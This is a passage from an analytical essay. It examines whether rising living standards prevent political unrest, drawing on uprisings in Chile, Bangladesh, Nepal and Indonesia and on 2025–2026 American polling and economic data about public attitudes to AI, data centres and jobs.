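This is better evidence than the essays offer, though it is still only a correlation. The gap is calculated by subtracting one number from another, so people can have a large gap just because their status is high, and high-status people protested more anyway. When Bargain and colleagues measured status by occupation and adjusted for occupation separately, the gap no longer had a clear effect. People whose friends or relatives protested were about 17 percentage points more likely to protest themselves, so part of the answer to Joignant and Garrido-Vergara's question may be that people went because someone they knew was going.

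All four explanations are probably partly true, but unequal treatment and the cost of living fit the evidence better than the income gap, which had been narrowing for two decades.

### Two rejected constitutions

The protests and the response to them left 36 people dead and more than 11,500 injured. Over 400 people suffered eye injuries, many of them from police pellets. On 15 November 2019 the main parties agreed to hold a referendum on replacing the constitution, which dated from Pinochet's rule and gave private companies a large role in public services. In October 2020, 78% of voters chose to replace it.

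An elected convention with a strong left-wing majority then wrote a draft that promised extensive social rights, and 62% of voters rejected it in September 2022. A second body, dominated by the right, wrote a very different draft, which about 56% rejected in December 2023. The old constitution, much amended, remains in force. In 2019, Edwards had been confident that a new constitution would guarantee rights to education and health.

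Chileans had agreed that the old rules were unfair without agreeing on new ones. The voters had also changed. Only about half of eligible voters took part in 2020, but voting was compulsory in 2022 and turnout rose to 86%, bringing in millions of people who had probably neither marched nor followed the debate closely. Even with a quarter of the population on the streets, the protests hadn't shown what everyone else wanted.

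Piñera served out his term, so Chile remained stable by the strictest measure of political stability, which is whether a revolt removes those in control. As Huntington would have expected, strong institutions gave the protesters another outlet for their anger, and a dangerous uprising gave way to four years of campaigning, first in a referendum and later in ordinary elections.

### Bangladesh's students and the reserved jobs

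Bangladesh was much poorer than Chile, but it had been growing faster. GDP grew by more than 6% a year on average from 2009, when Sheikh Hasina became prime minister for the second time, to 2023. Ordinary households shared in the growth. The proportion of people below the national poverty line fell from 31.5% in 2010 to 18.7% in 2022. Income inequality, as measured by the Gini index, rose from about 46 to 50, but inequality in spending hardly changed.

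The last two years before the uprising were much worse. Inflation was above 9% for most of the period from early 2023, and food prices rose even faster. According to official figures, inflation was nearly 10% and wage growth under 8% in the year to June 2024, so a typical wage bought about 2% less than a year earlier, even though GDP was still growing. Bangladeshis' average rating of their lives fell from 5.2 out of 10 for 2019–21 to 3.9 for 2021–23, according to the World Happiness Report. Of the four countries, Bangladesh comes closest to Davies's J-curve, though GDP figures alone don't show the reversal.

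Growth had also created few of the jobs that graduates wanted. About 12% of them were unemployed, more than three times the national rate, and several hundred thousand competed each year for some 3,000 civil service posts. The government had reserved 56% of these posts for particular groups, including 30% for the descendants of people who had fought for independence in 1971. Many students saw this as a way to reward supporters of Hasina's party, which had led the independence movement. She abolished the quotas after protests in 2018, but a court restored them in June 2024.

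Because 56% of the 3,000 posts were reserved, applicants outside the favoured groups could compete for only 1,320. The quotas cut the chances of a student who had spent years preparing for the examination by more than half, regardless of how fast the economy was growing.

Students began large protests in early July. At a press conference on 14 July, Hasina asked whether the jobs should go to the grandchildren of people who had collaborated with Pakistan in 1971, which the students took as an insult. She also said that her former servant had amassed 4 billion taka, about $34 million. Over the next few days, members of her party's student wing attacked demonstrators, and police shot dead an unarmed student, Abu Sayed, on camera. The government cut off the internet and imposed a curfew.

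On 21 July the Supreme Court reduced the quotas to 7%, which gave the students most of what they had asked for. By then the police had killed well over a hundred people, and the students wanted those responsible punished. Parents, teachers, garment workers and rickshaw drivers had joined them. On 3 August the student leaders replaced their list of demands with a single demand that Hasina resign. The army's commanders decided the following night not to fire on civilians to enforce the curfew, and on 5 August she fled to India as crowds approached her residence. The United Nations human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people had died, most of them shot by the security forces. Muhammad Yunus, an economist who had won the Nobel Peace Prize, became head of an interim government.

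Hasina had removed most of the political outlets for discontent that Chileans still had. The main opposition party had boycotted the January 2024 election because it expected her to rig it, and many of its leaders were in jail. A dispute about recruitment could therefore turn, within three weeks, into a dispute about who ruled the country. Lower inflation would probably have kept some workers from joining the protests, but people would still have been angry about the quota and the deaths.

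### Nepal and Indonesia in 2025

Parts of this pattern recurred in two outbreaks of unrest in 2025. One was in Nepal, where the economy was growing by over 4% a year and inflation was below 3%. But about one in five young people was unemployed, and some 2,000 people left the country every day to work abroad. In the summer young Nepalis shared videos of politicians' children, whom they called "nepo kids", showing off designer goods and foreign holidays. On 4 September the government blocked 26 social media platforms. On 8 September police shot dead 19 protesters. The next day crowds burned the parliament building, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. More than 70 people died in the unrest.

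Indonesia's economy was growing by about 5% a year, again with low inflation, but official figures showed the middle class shrinking from 57 million people in 2019 to 48 million in 2024. In August 2025 people learned that members of parliament were receiving a monthly housing allowance of 50 million rupiah, about $3,000 and nearly ten times Jakarta's minimum wage. Protests turned into riots after a police vehicle ran over and killed Affan Kurniawan, a young motorcycle-taxi driver. President Prabowo Subianto announced that parliament would withdraw the allowance, and his government survived.

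### Five recurring failures

Five complaints come up repeatedly in these six countries.

| Failure | Clearest examples | Where it was weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked advancement | Graduates without suitable work in Tunisia, Egypt, Bangladesh and Nepal | Chile, where most graduates had jobs but their degrees had lost value |
| Visible privilege | Ben Ali's family businesses; Nepal's "nepo kids"; Indonesia's housing allowances | Egypt, where much of the top wealth was hard to see |
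| Unfair rules | Bangladesh's job quotas; lenient treatment of tax fraud in Chile | Nepal, where the blocked websites affected everyone |
| Dear essentials | Food in Egypt and Bangladesh; healthcare and transport in Chile | Nepal and Indonesia, where inflation was low |
| Violence by the state | Deaths that enlarged the crowds in Tunisia, Bangladesh, Nepal and Indonesia | None of the six |

Of the failures behind unrest in these countries, higher consumption directly addresses only the high cost of essentials, which was also the one most often absent. An AI boom might make food, medicine and tutoring very cheap, which would remove a real source of anger. But the boom would do nothing by itself about biased courts or police killings, and it could make blocked advancement worse by ending whole professions. If nobody had a career, though, people might feel less cheated than the Bangladeshi students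 who watched others get the jobs they wanted.

Privilege seems to cause the most anger when people can connect it to a rule or a person. Few Indonesians could have said how unequal their country was, but anyone could compare a politician's housing allowance of 50 million rupiah with a month's pay. Ownership of AI companies may be harder to resent in this way, at least until the owners ask for favours such as cheap electricity or exemption from a law.

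Unlike the other failures, state violence usually comes after protest has begun. It turned complaints about fares, quotas and allowances into questions about whether the government had any right to rule. In Tunisia, Egypt and Bangladesh, the violence had a limit because the army eventually declined to continue. A government with autonomous weapons might not face that limit.

### Countries with the same failures and no revolution

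All six countries are on this list because they had serious unrest, which makes the five failures look more decisive than they are. Many countries have jobless graduates, corrupt elites and expensive housing for decades without an uprising. Suppose 60 out of 100 growing countries have these failures and six of them have an uprising, as do two of the other 40. The failures then raise the risk of an uprising only from 5% to 10%. But someone who studied only the eight uprisings would find the failures in three-quarters of them and might think they had found the cause.

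Morocco and Jordan both had protests in 2011, but their kings stayed in power, although Ianchovichina's figures show problems there similar to those in Tunisia and Egypt. On a corruption index where lower scores are worse, Tunisia fell from 5.2 to 4.3 between 2000 and 2010, and Morocco fell further, from 4.7 to 3.4. Between 2009 and 2012, the share of people dissatisfied with their lives rose by 74% in Tunisia, 71% in Egypt and 92% in Jordan. These dissatisfaction figures extend past the uprisings, so they reflect consequences as well as causes, but they don't suggest that Jordanians were more content than Tunisians. Ianchovichina credits the kings' survival partly to money from the Gulf states and partly to quick reforms that at least appeared to share power.

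Governments can sometimes end protests by force. In November 2019, while Chileans were marching, Iran's government raised the price of fuel and protests broke out across the country. Security forces killed at least 300 people, the government shut down the internet, and the protests ended within days. China and Bahrain had also used force successfully. Chile's and Bangladesh's governments killed people and then faced larger crowds, perhaps more because there were limits on what their forces were willing to do than because repression generally makes people angrier.

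Tunisia and Chile show that mass unrest can break out even after years of real gains for ordinary households. One clear case is enough to establish this. But the countries in this section were chosen because they had uprisings, so they can't be used to estimate how often rising consumption prevents unrest.

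## Public reaction to AI since 2025

Since 2025, pollsters and reporters have recorded how people respond to AI itself, whereas no government in the country histories fell or survived because of AI. Most of this evidence is American, and it comes from people who still have jobs and votes. It is a fair test of the material bargain only if living standards are rising, and it is unclear whether they are in the United States in 2026.

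### Growth without higher pay

Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that business investment in AI and consumer spending drove U.S. economic growth in the third quarter. The 4.3% is an annual rate, equivalent to growth of about 1.1% in the quarter itself. The government's first estimate was that consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8%, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*.

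Pay did not keep up with prices over the year to September, and average hourly earnings fell 0.7% after adjusting for inflation (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Real average hourly earnings decreased 0.7 percent*, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Wage Growth Reaches 3.1% as October CPI Rises 0.4%* (2026) puts average pay at $38 an hour and unemployment at only 4.1%. For a full-time worker on that wage, a 0.7% loss is roughly $530 a year.

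Americans were spending more while their hourly pay bought slightly less. Tax cuts and refunds made up some of the difference. In the Kansas Press Association's *US economy heats up on AI investment, consumer spending* (2026), the economist Heather Long warns that many consumers have little cushion left against higher prices, and that AI investment will probably slow. Brown notes that inflation-adjusted consumer spending had already stalled in October.

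Workers' share of income also fell. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, the smallest share in nearly a century, while corporate profits took a record share. This figure can't be compared directly with the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite, because gross domestic income includes money that only replaces worn-out buildings and machines.

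AI may not have caused much of the long decline in workers' share of economic output. According to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026), economists disagree about how much of it comes from automation, weaker bargaining power or changes in how businesses record their income. The share is still far above the 7% in the hypothetical society, but Americans' pay has not yet risen, whereas the public's income in that society doubled.

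AI's effect on prices has been uneven. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests was falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents within 18 months. But people need a device to use AI, and data centres have made the memory chips those devices use scarce. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that the market researcher IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise about 29% that year. IDC also forecast that sales of phones under $200 would fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

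Rainey reports that data centres also crowded out home building, with housing investment falling at a 3.3% annual rate. This is a mild example of what Kulveit and colleagues feared, that AI would compete with people for resources. Access to cheap chatbots does little to help people pay for housing.

### Why Americans feel poorer

Blue Rose Research surveyed 6,265 Americans in December 2025 for *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), and 61% said their life had become less affordable over the past year, while 9% said more affordable. Falling real pay could explain some of this dissatisfaction in 2026, but Americans were complaining about the cost of living while measured incomes were still rising.

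In November 2025 the investment strategist Michael Green started a long argument by claiming that a family of four needed about $140,000 a year to escape poverty, more than four times the official poverty line. The government had originally set that line at three times the cost of a basic diet, because families in the 1950s and 1960s spent about a third of their income on food. Families now spend a much smaller share on food and more on housing, healthcare and childcare, so Green used a much larger multiplier. Critics replied that his figure would classify a typical family as poor, even though such families have bigger homes and better food and medicine than their grandparents did.

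The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tried to reconcile the two sides. He accepted that real incomes had risen, but argued that people had come to expect more and that law and custom also required them to buy more. Suppose a family earns 100 and needs to spend 80 to live in a way others consider acceptable. Years later it earns 120, but the acceptable minimum has risen to 104 because parents now have to pay for supervision and safety equipment that nobody used to expect. The family earns 20% more and has better things, but it has 16 left over instead of 20.

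This explanation is hard to test, because people disagree about which purchases are necessary. But it does show how an AI boom could disappoint people even if their incomes didn't fall. If schools assumed that every child had an AI tutor at home, a family would have to pay for one just to keep up. Competition for positional goods would have a similar effect. Falling prices would help only if they fell faster than the list of necessities grew.

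### More worried than hopeful

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos. It includes only surveys of randomly chosen people, since online polls that anyone can join may attract unusual respondents. The table shows four of the five surveys.

| Survey in 2026 | What it asked about AI | Positive | Negative | Adults surveyed |
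|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More excited or more concerned about its growing use in daily life | 9% | 52% | 3,488 |
| Annenberg, June–July | Effect on the country over the next decade | 17% | 42% | 1,320 |
| Quinnipiac, March | More good or more harm in day-to-day life | 34% | 55% | 1,397 |
| Ipsos, October | Good or bad for society | 42% | 57% | 2,545 |

The share of people with a negative view of AI varies much less between surveys than the share with a positive view. In Pew's survey, 37% took a middle option, and Gallup, which also offered one, found only 9% with a positive view. When people have to choose a side, many who have no strong feelings call AI good. In Pew's surveys, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026.

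Small changes in a question's wording can change the answers a great deal. In the Blue Rose slides, 44% of people were optimistic and 41% pessimistic about "the future development" of AI, but only 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic about its long-term impact on society as a whole. Roser would have left these results out because Blue Rose uses online panels.

People are less gloomy about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), on the Ipsos survey, reports that 50% thought AI was good for them personally and 49% bad. Someone may like using AI but worry about a nephew who can't find a first job. Adults under 30 were the most negative, with 65% calling AI bad for society, although Blue Rose found younger people slightly more hopeful than older ones.

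Most Americans want AI to slow down. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said "too fast". In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered several choices, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that people wanted development slowed but not halted, and that they were hopeful about science but worried about jobs.

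Party differences are growing. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Some of this gap may reflect opinions of President Donald Trump, who has opposed a slowdown.

The autumn polls were taken after Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September, warning that AI could escape human control, and while company leaders were calling for a slowdown. These events probably raised some of the numbers, but the public was already pessimistic. In September, Quinnipiac found that 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good, about the same as in March.

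The evidence above doesn't measure how much people care about AI compared with other issues. In January 2026, Blue Rose ranked AI 29th in importance out of 39 issues, though it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. A government could survive a lot of disapproval over an issue that ranks this low.

### Jobs before cheques

The simplest AI version of the material bargain would be to send people cheques, an idea Americans like less than most of the alternatives. *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (CSAIP, 2026) reports a survey that Blue Rose ran for CSAIP, a group that works on sharing the gains from AI. Respondents read short arguments for and against a policy, then chose to support or oppose it, with no undecided option. Of 79 economic policies, 61 had more supporters than opponents. The twelve most popular led by at least 40 percentage points, for example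 70% to 30%.

CSAIP sorted the policies into four groups. Those on jobs and training had significantly more support than those on income support, taxation or ownership. These results are for whole groups, so a particular kind of guaranteed income might still have more support than a particular training scheme. Blue Rose had asked a more direct question in March 2026, when it polled 6,594 people on what the government should prioritise if AI destroyed jobs. Creating good jobs was the choice of 54%, while 17% chose giving people money directly and 15% wanted the government to stay out of it.

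Support for a basic income looks much higher when people can approve of several policies at once, though few would choose it over a job. When Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked voters about taxing AI companies to fund different programmes, 74% supported using the tax for job training, 74% for job creation, 70% for more unemployment insurance and 59% for a universal basic income.

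Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a Blue Rose survey that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Even among the keenest groups, young people and non-voters, fewer than 30% welcomed the chance to pursue their own interests. Most respondents saw jobs as a source of dignity and purpose and preferred guaranteed jobs to a basic income. Consistent Democratic voters were the main exception.

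Blue Rose works for Democrats, and ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) calls the firm's slides a party messaging document. ITIF, a think tank that takes money from technology companies, notes that the last slide measures which messages about AI win votes for Democrats. This is a good reason to be careful with the more loaded questions, such as one that asked people to choose between "rigged for the elite" and "mostly fair". It is a weaker objection to the result on jobs, which other pollsters have also found. More in Common's *An Unexpected Solution to AI Economic Uncertainty* reports that Americans were seven times more likely to support pay and training earned through national service than something like a basic income. A Milken-Harris poll described by Fortune (2026) found that workers wanted help with the transition, including wage insurance and free training, rather than income support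 alone.

These people answered when unemployment was about 4%. Someone who works may see a basic income as charity, but might see it more as a right if their whole profession disappeared. The jobs they prefer would also be hard to provide if machines could do nearly all of them better, and people might not find much dignity in work the government invented to keep them busy. Even so, the polls suggest that a payment equal to someone's old wage would not fully replace the job, so those in control would have to pay more than the lost wages or offer something besides money.

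### Fear of harm and objection to power

People can dislike AI because it may hurt them, or because a few people control it. Rising consumption would do more to ease the first complaint, because another income can reassure someone who fears losing theirs. Someone who objects to being governed by AI companies may keep objecting however much the companies pay.

Most of the polling is about harm. In the ABC survey, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33% that it would cause human extinction. A majority, 54%, also saw a high risk of more economic inequality. That share was similar among rich and poor respondents but differed by party, at 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans.

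Even the answers about jobs partly reflect mood. Blue Rose found that 56% of people were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, while 52% were concerned about losing one for any reason. Losing a job for any reason includes losing it to AI, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. Mentioning AI seems to have made some people more anxious than the thought of unemployment did.

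Polls provide good evidence that people distrust AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, and only 3% trusted them a lot. In a Blue Rose poll, 56% did not trust claims by government and technology leaders that AI would create "economic productivity that benefits everyone", while 36% did. Hirschman's tunnel effect depends on people expecting to benefit soon after others do, and most Americans don't seem to expect that from AI.

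Many also want a share of the ownership. Ramamurti reports that equal ownership by every citizen was the most popular answer to who should own robots and AI systems, and that even Trump voters preferred broad sharing to private ownership. *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half* (Cawley, 2026) describes growing support for moving half of AI companies' stock into a public wealth fund. But people might want equal ownership mainly for the income. The pollsters didn't ask whether people would still want shares if the companies offered them the same money without any.

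*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) suggests that many people mind losing jobs more than they mind companies getting rich. It uses a spring 2024 survey in 11 countries that described different effects of AI at work. Demand for strict rules was highest when jobs disappeared and firms made no extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. If people had objected mainly to the concentration of wealth, demand should have been highest when job losses enriched the owners. Respondents may have thought that profits would at least help the economy. Voters on the left wanted stricter rules than those on the right, but the effect on jobs changed opinions across the political spectrum.

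Two common poll answers are not clear evidence of opposition to concentrated power. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but AI would also be under human control if a dictator commanded an obedient drone army. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents acting on their own, but the people they had in mind could be criminals or foreign governments as well as an elite at home.

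The most direct evidence on whether Americans would accept material gains in place of rights comes from a poll question that did not mention AI. In December 2025 Blue Rose asked which changes Americans most wanted in the next few years. Changes to basic economic needs, such as healthcare, taxes and grocery prices, were the choice of 65%, while 27% chose changes to "the kind of country America is", such as limiting the government's use of force and protecting fundamental rights. The result is consistent with a willingness to make that trade, but it doesn't establish one. People were choosing what they wanted changed, and many may have left out rights because they still felt secure in them. They might answer differently if asked to give up their vote for cheaper groceries.

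### Data centres, elections and violence

The most effective opposition has been to data centres. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building new ones, according to the ABC survey, and even more oppose one in their own community. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that local resistance helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a project linked to Amazon.

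Van Zomeren and colleagues found that people are most likely to act on an injustice when they can trace it to a particular decision. A data centre gives them such a decision, because it visibly affects a specific neighbourhood and goes through a planning hearing. It also needs permission, so a few hundred residents can have a real influence on the project. However, the developer in Tucson went on to pursue the same site without the city's help, and companies can often move a project to a place with fewer objectors or to another country.

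Residents near data centres have mostly complained about electricity bills, water, noise and land. Companies can pay to address these complaints. Microsoft offered a small material bargain of this kind in January 2026, when it promised to cover its full power costs so that its data centres would not raise local bills. If such offers end most of the opposition, it will have been about costs, but if people still refuse, they probably object to something else about the companies.

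Data centres also became an election issue. In November 2025 Georgia's voters replaced two Republicans on the commission that regulates electricity prices, after a campaign about rising bills and data centres' electricity use. *Fortune*'s report on the AP-NORC poll says that data centres had become prominent in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections. It also says that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. Voters who wanted to punish AI companies had no obvious party to vote for, so it is hard to tell from the national result what voters thought of AI.

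AI companies and their investors were spending on the same elections. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stricter rules. Voters could choose between the two positions, but the AI industry was funding advertisements for both.

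Some opposition to AI has turned violent. In April 2026 someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers". A few days later a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt in either attack. Crowds in Los Angeles burned several driverless taxis in June 2025, but they were protesting against immigration raids. A handful of attacks in a country of about 340 million people is weak evidence of what the public thinks, though it may indicate how AI executives will want to live and whom they will want to be protected from.

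Most people who worry about AI have done nothing about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told reporters covering the AP-NORC poll that he could imagine self-driving trucks running day and night in place of his own. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he added. Someone who saw only that he was still driving his truck might think he was satisfied.

### Whether prosperity could calm people

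Some supporters of AI think visible benefits would win people over. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible alliances in Congress. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans could join to curb technology companies and slow AI down, or pragmatists from both parties could speed up its adoption and make sure it brings tangible benefits. The centre, part of ITIF, prefers the second.

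The polls give this view some support. Half of Americans think AI is good for them, and Sacchi and Buzzelli's respondents were less worried when AI created jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a survey of more than 7,300 adults in which people expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to add jobs. If the jobs did come, many would presumably be relieved. Semafor reports a poll in which four in ten workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000. People who expect to gain are more willing to welcome AI, as the centre's argument requires.

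But most people would receive those benefits through work, which is different from being promised abundance without work. Prosperity would also have to overcome public distrust of those who promise it, and the 2026 boom has made that harder. CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* links the public's gloom to the fall in workers' share of income. People whose pay has fallen behind prices during a year of fast growth have reason to doubt further promises of prosperity.

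Several years of rising hourly pay would test the centre's view much better than 2026 has. If opposition to AI then faded while trust in its owners stayed low, that would suggest most people had been worried about their incomes and could accept the concentration of power. If opposition stayed high among people who were clearly better off, higher pay would probably not be enough to end it.
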